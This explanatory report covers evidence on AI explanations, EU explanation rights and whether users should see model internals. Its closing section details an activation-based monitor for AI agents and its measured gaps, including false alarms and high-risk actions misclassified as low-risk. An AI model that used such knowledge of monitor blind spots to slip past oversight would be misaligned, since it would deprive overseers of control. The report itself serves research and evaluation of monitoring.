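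A preregistered review, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, began with 26,290 records and ended with 229 experiments on people. That is also just under 1%, but it only weakly supports the 0.7% figure, because a broad database search normally returns many irrelevant records. The count is more informative than the percentage because it shows that researchers have run a fair number of experiments, even if these cover a small part of the field.

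Poor testing is another problem. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues identified, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Others relied on students or on two or three experts. Some measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones that contained grammatical or logical errors. A method could easily pass such a test without helping anyone catch a mistake.

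Belosevic found related gaps in studies of language models. Many designs rely on users already knowing how to interpret a confidence score or a heatmap. It is often unclear whether people benefit from features for checking answers or ignore them. Most explanations cover one answer at a time, so they don't help users learn what kinds of mistakes a model tends to make.

### What the combined experiments show

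Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give companies little reason to expect large benefits from explanations. The broadest, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with an AI to people alone and to the AI alone.

People with an AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with an AI would do better than about 74% of people working alone. But on average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better in each experiment (g = −0.23).

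| Experiments included | Combination compared with the better of person and AI (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The last two rows suggest a reason. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. They cite an experiment on identifying birds in which people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. As language models get better at ordinary questions, more users will be in the second situation, where their own judgement tends to make the result worse than the AI's alone.

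Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to any of this. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. The advice seems too strong for chatbots, because about 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options and most of the experiments predate ChatGPT. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so some explanations could help and others harm even though the average effect is near zero.

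A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), combines experiments with a total of 4,589 participants. People did better with AI advice and explanations than with no support, but adding explanations to the advice improved their performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so the real gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

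In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose over the stages. Judging from the reported statistics, there were only about 27 participants, so the one-point drop is not meaningful by itself.

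Explanations seem to go along with slightly higher trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20. Squaring this shows that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies mainly concern AI that doesn't generate text.

Explanations may do little for users who get no feedback on their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies collected by Vaccaro and colleagues and found more positive results where people received explanations and also learned whether their decisions had been right. Most chatbot users never find out whether they were right, so they can't learn which explanations deserve attention.

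The experiments on chatbot explanations, heatmaps and dashboards have mostly lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, so they also can't show what happens when people use a display for months. People might learn to recognise its weaknesses, or they might stop looking at it, as many do with warnings they see every day. Only a company with a popular chatbot could easily test a display on a large number of people in their normal work. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. If they haven't, they have little evidence to justify offering the displays, and researchers can't collect that evidence until someone offers them.

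### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to some explanations, but not to a trace of how a chatbot produced its answer. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a decision about them entirely by automated means and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

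In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data.

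According to the Court, it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. To use invented figures, she might be told that she would have passed with an income of €24,000 instead of €19,000, or with one fewer unpaid bill. This resembles the removal test behind some word heatmaps, but it gives the person a sentence they can act on.

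The requirement to describe what the agency actually did also rules out some easy solutions. If a bank used a language model to reject loan applications, it probably couldn't comply by asking the model to write a plausible reason afterwards. It would have to show that the reason matched the procedure, so in this limited sense the ruling requires explanations to be faithful as well as clear.

The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain just because its method is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. Some of the information may therefore reach only the authority or court.

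Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the main elements of the decision and the role the AI played. Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 can apply when a person makes the final decision with the AI's help.

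Article 86 fell under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for hiring, credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on that list, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether anyone can use the article before then.

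Most conversations with chatbots fall outside both rights. If someone asks ChatGPT whether they can afford a mortgage, the answer may influence them, but nobody has made a decision about them. If a bank uses the same model to reject their application, the rights may apply, and the bank would then have to provide the explanation. The applicant needs to know which information counted against them and how to challenge the result. A list of active features would be even harder to understand than the formula that the Court considered inadequate.

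*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that complying with these laws is more likely to depend on reconstructing an AI agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and results than on showing its chain of thought.

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary may show that a provider used a particular collection of web pages, but users can't use it to trace an answer to a document in that collection. Overall, the law gives companies strong reasons to keep records of important decisions but almost none to show ordinary users a model's activations.

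### Should users see internal readings?

Researchers also disagree about whether these tools should reach end users. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can check whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, without needing to know how the AI found the route.

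By this standard, a link to the right paragraph is more useful to most people than an attribution graph, even a faithful one. Fok and Weld also accept that many tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, no display can let a patient verify a diagnosis within a minute. They therefore distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it as a strategy. It can be sensible to follow an AI that is usually more accurate than you, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case.

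Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, takes almost the opposite view. She argues that an explanation tends to end inquiry, because the user passively receives it from a system presented as an authority. She wants people without technical training to work directly with a model's intermediate layers. A reader could pick a word, follow how the model's representation of it changes from layer to layer, and write notes beside the changes, much as medieval readers wrote in the margins of manuscripts.

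She uses the comparison with books to respond to the objection that activations are too difficult for ordinary people. Early manuscripts often had no spaces between words, and only a few specialists could use them. Better layouts and room for notes gradually made books usable for many more readers. But margin notes are about words that people already understand, whereas a path through a model's layers has no obvious meaning to start from. Her prototype uses GPT-2 with 12 layers and 124 million weights, and she had not yet tested it with users.

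The evidence favours Fok and Weld on questions of fact. People need a way to check an answer, and a correct account of how the model computed it wouldn't show whether it was true. Their argument is weaker for questions about how a chatbot treats its users. No outside document could have shown TalkTuner's users that the model had misjudged their gender and changed its advice to match. To discover this, they needed either to see a reading of the model's internal state or to ask the same question under several identities.

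A third possibility is for experts to inspect the model on users' behalf, as engineers inspect lifts. Experts can spend hours on a doubtful feature and test whether its label is right. But users would depend on what the experts chose to look for. Ziems and colleagues point out that most end users already have little influence over how companies design these models. For a closed model, the only experts with full access are the company's employees and people it has invited.

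### Internal monitoring in banks

Banks are a plausible place for expert inspection to begin, because regulators expect them to justify the models they use. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) argue for reading the internals of language models in finance. Both work at Barclays but write in a personal capacity. They say these methods are not yet widely adopted, and list SHAP, decision trees and tests with altered inputs among the established ways of explaining financial models.

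One proposal in Bochman's summary of Tatsat's talk would let experts use internal readings without showing them to customers. Software would check whether features related to finance were active while a chatbot answered a financial question. If their activity fell below a threshold, the software would add information to the prompt or require sources before the chatbot answered, so the customer would get a better-supported answer. The threshold would need careful adjustment, though, since finance features can be active even when the model gets the facts wrong.

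*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, tests a monitor for AI agents. An agent that needs a tool, for example to look up a company's latest accounts, may answer from memory instead. The monitor reads the model's activations just before each action, and a sparse autoencoder converts them into features. One probe uses these features to estimate whether the next step requires a tool. A second probe classifies the risk of the action as low, medium or high. Staff could then let the action continue, review it or block it.

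They tested the monitor on two open models with public data, and the paper doesn't report that Barclays uses it. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The first probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. On a separate set of test steps, it raised a false alarm in 23% of the cases where no tool was needed (225 of 966). This false alarm rate could be acceptable to a team that reviews a few important actions, but it would quickly annoy a person using a chatbot.

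The second probe is less convincing than its accuracy suggests. It classified 90.3% of GPT-OSS's tool actions correctly, but 876 of the 987 actions were low-risk, so a program that called every action low-risk would have scored 88.8%. Of the 69 high-risk actions, the probe identified 49 and labelled 17, about a quarter, as low-risk. A bank that automatically approved actions labelled low-risk would have let those 17 through.

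Tatsat and Shater found that a simpler probe on the raw activations was more accurate on the same kind of data. They prefer the version with features because it gives auditors something to inspect when they investigate a warning. But the strongest features in the probe that estimates whether a tool is needed have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". An auditor may learn from these only that the conversation was about finance. The labels for risk are somewhat better, since several concern passwords and logging in, but one is "motivation / overcoming challenges".

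The researchers also removed the strongest features to see whether the monitor's decision changed. Removing ten of them reversed the first probe's decision in four of ten test steps with GPT-OSS. This shows which features the probe depends on, but not that they caused the agent to use a tool, because the experiment changed the probe's input and not the agent. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave the stronger test for future work.

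Expert tools therefore share some weaknesses with displays for the public, although trained staff are better placed to notice them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes AI agents that audit other models and can use probes, sparse autoencoders and similar tools. In one comparison it cites, tools that read the audited model's internals gave these agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour.
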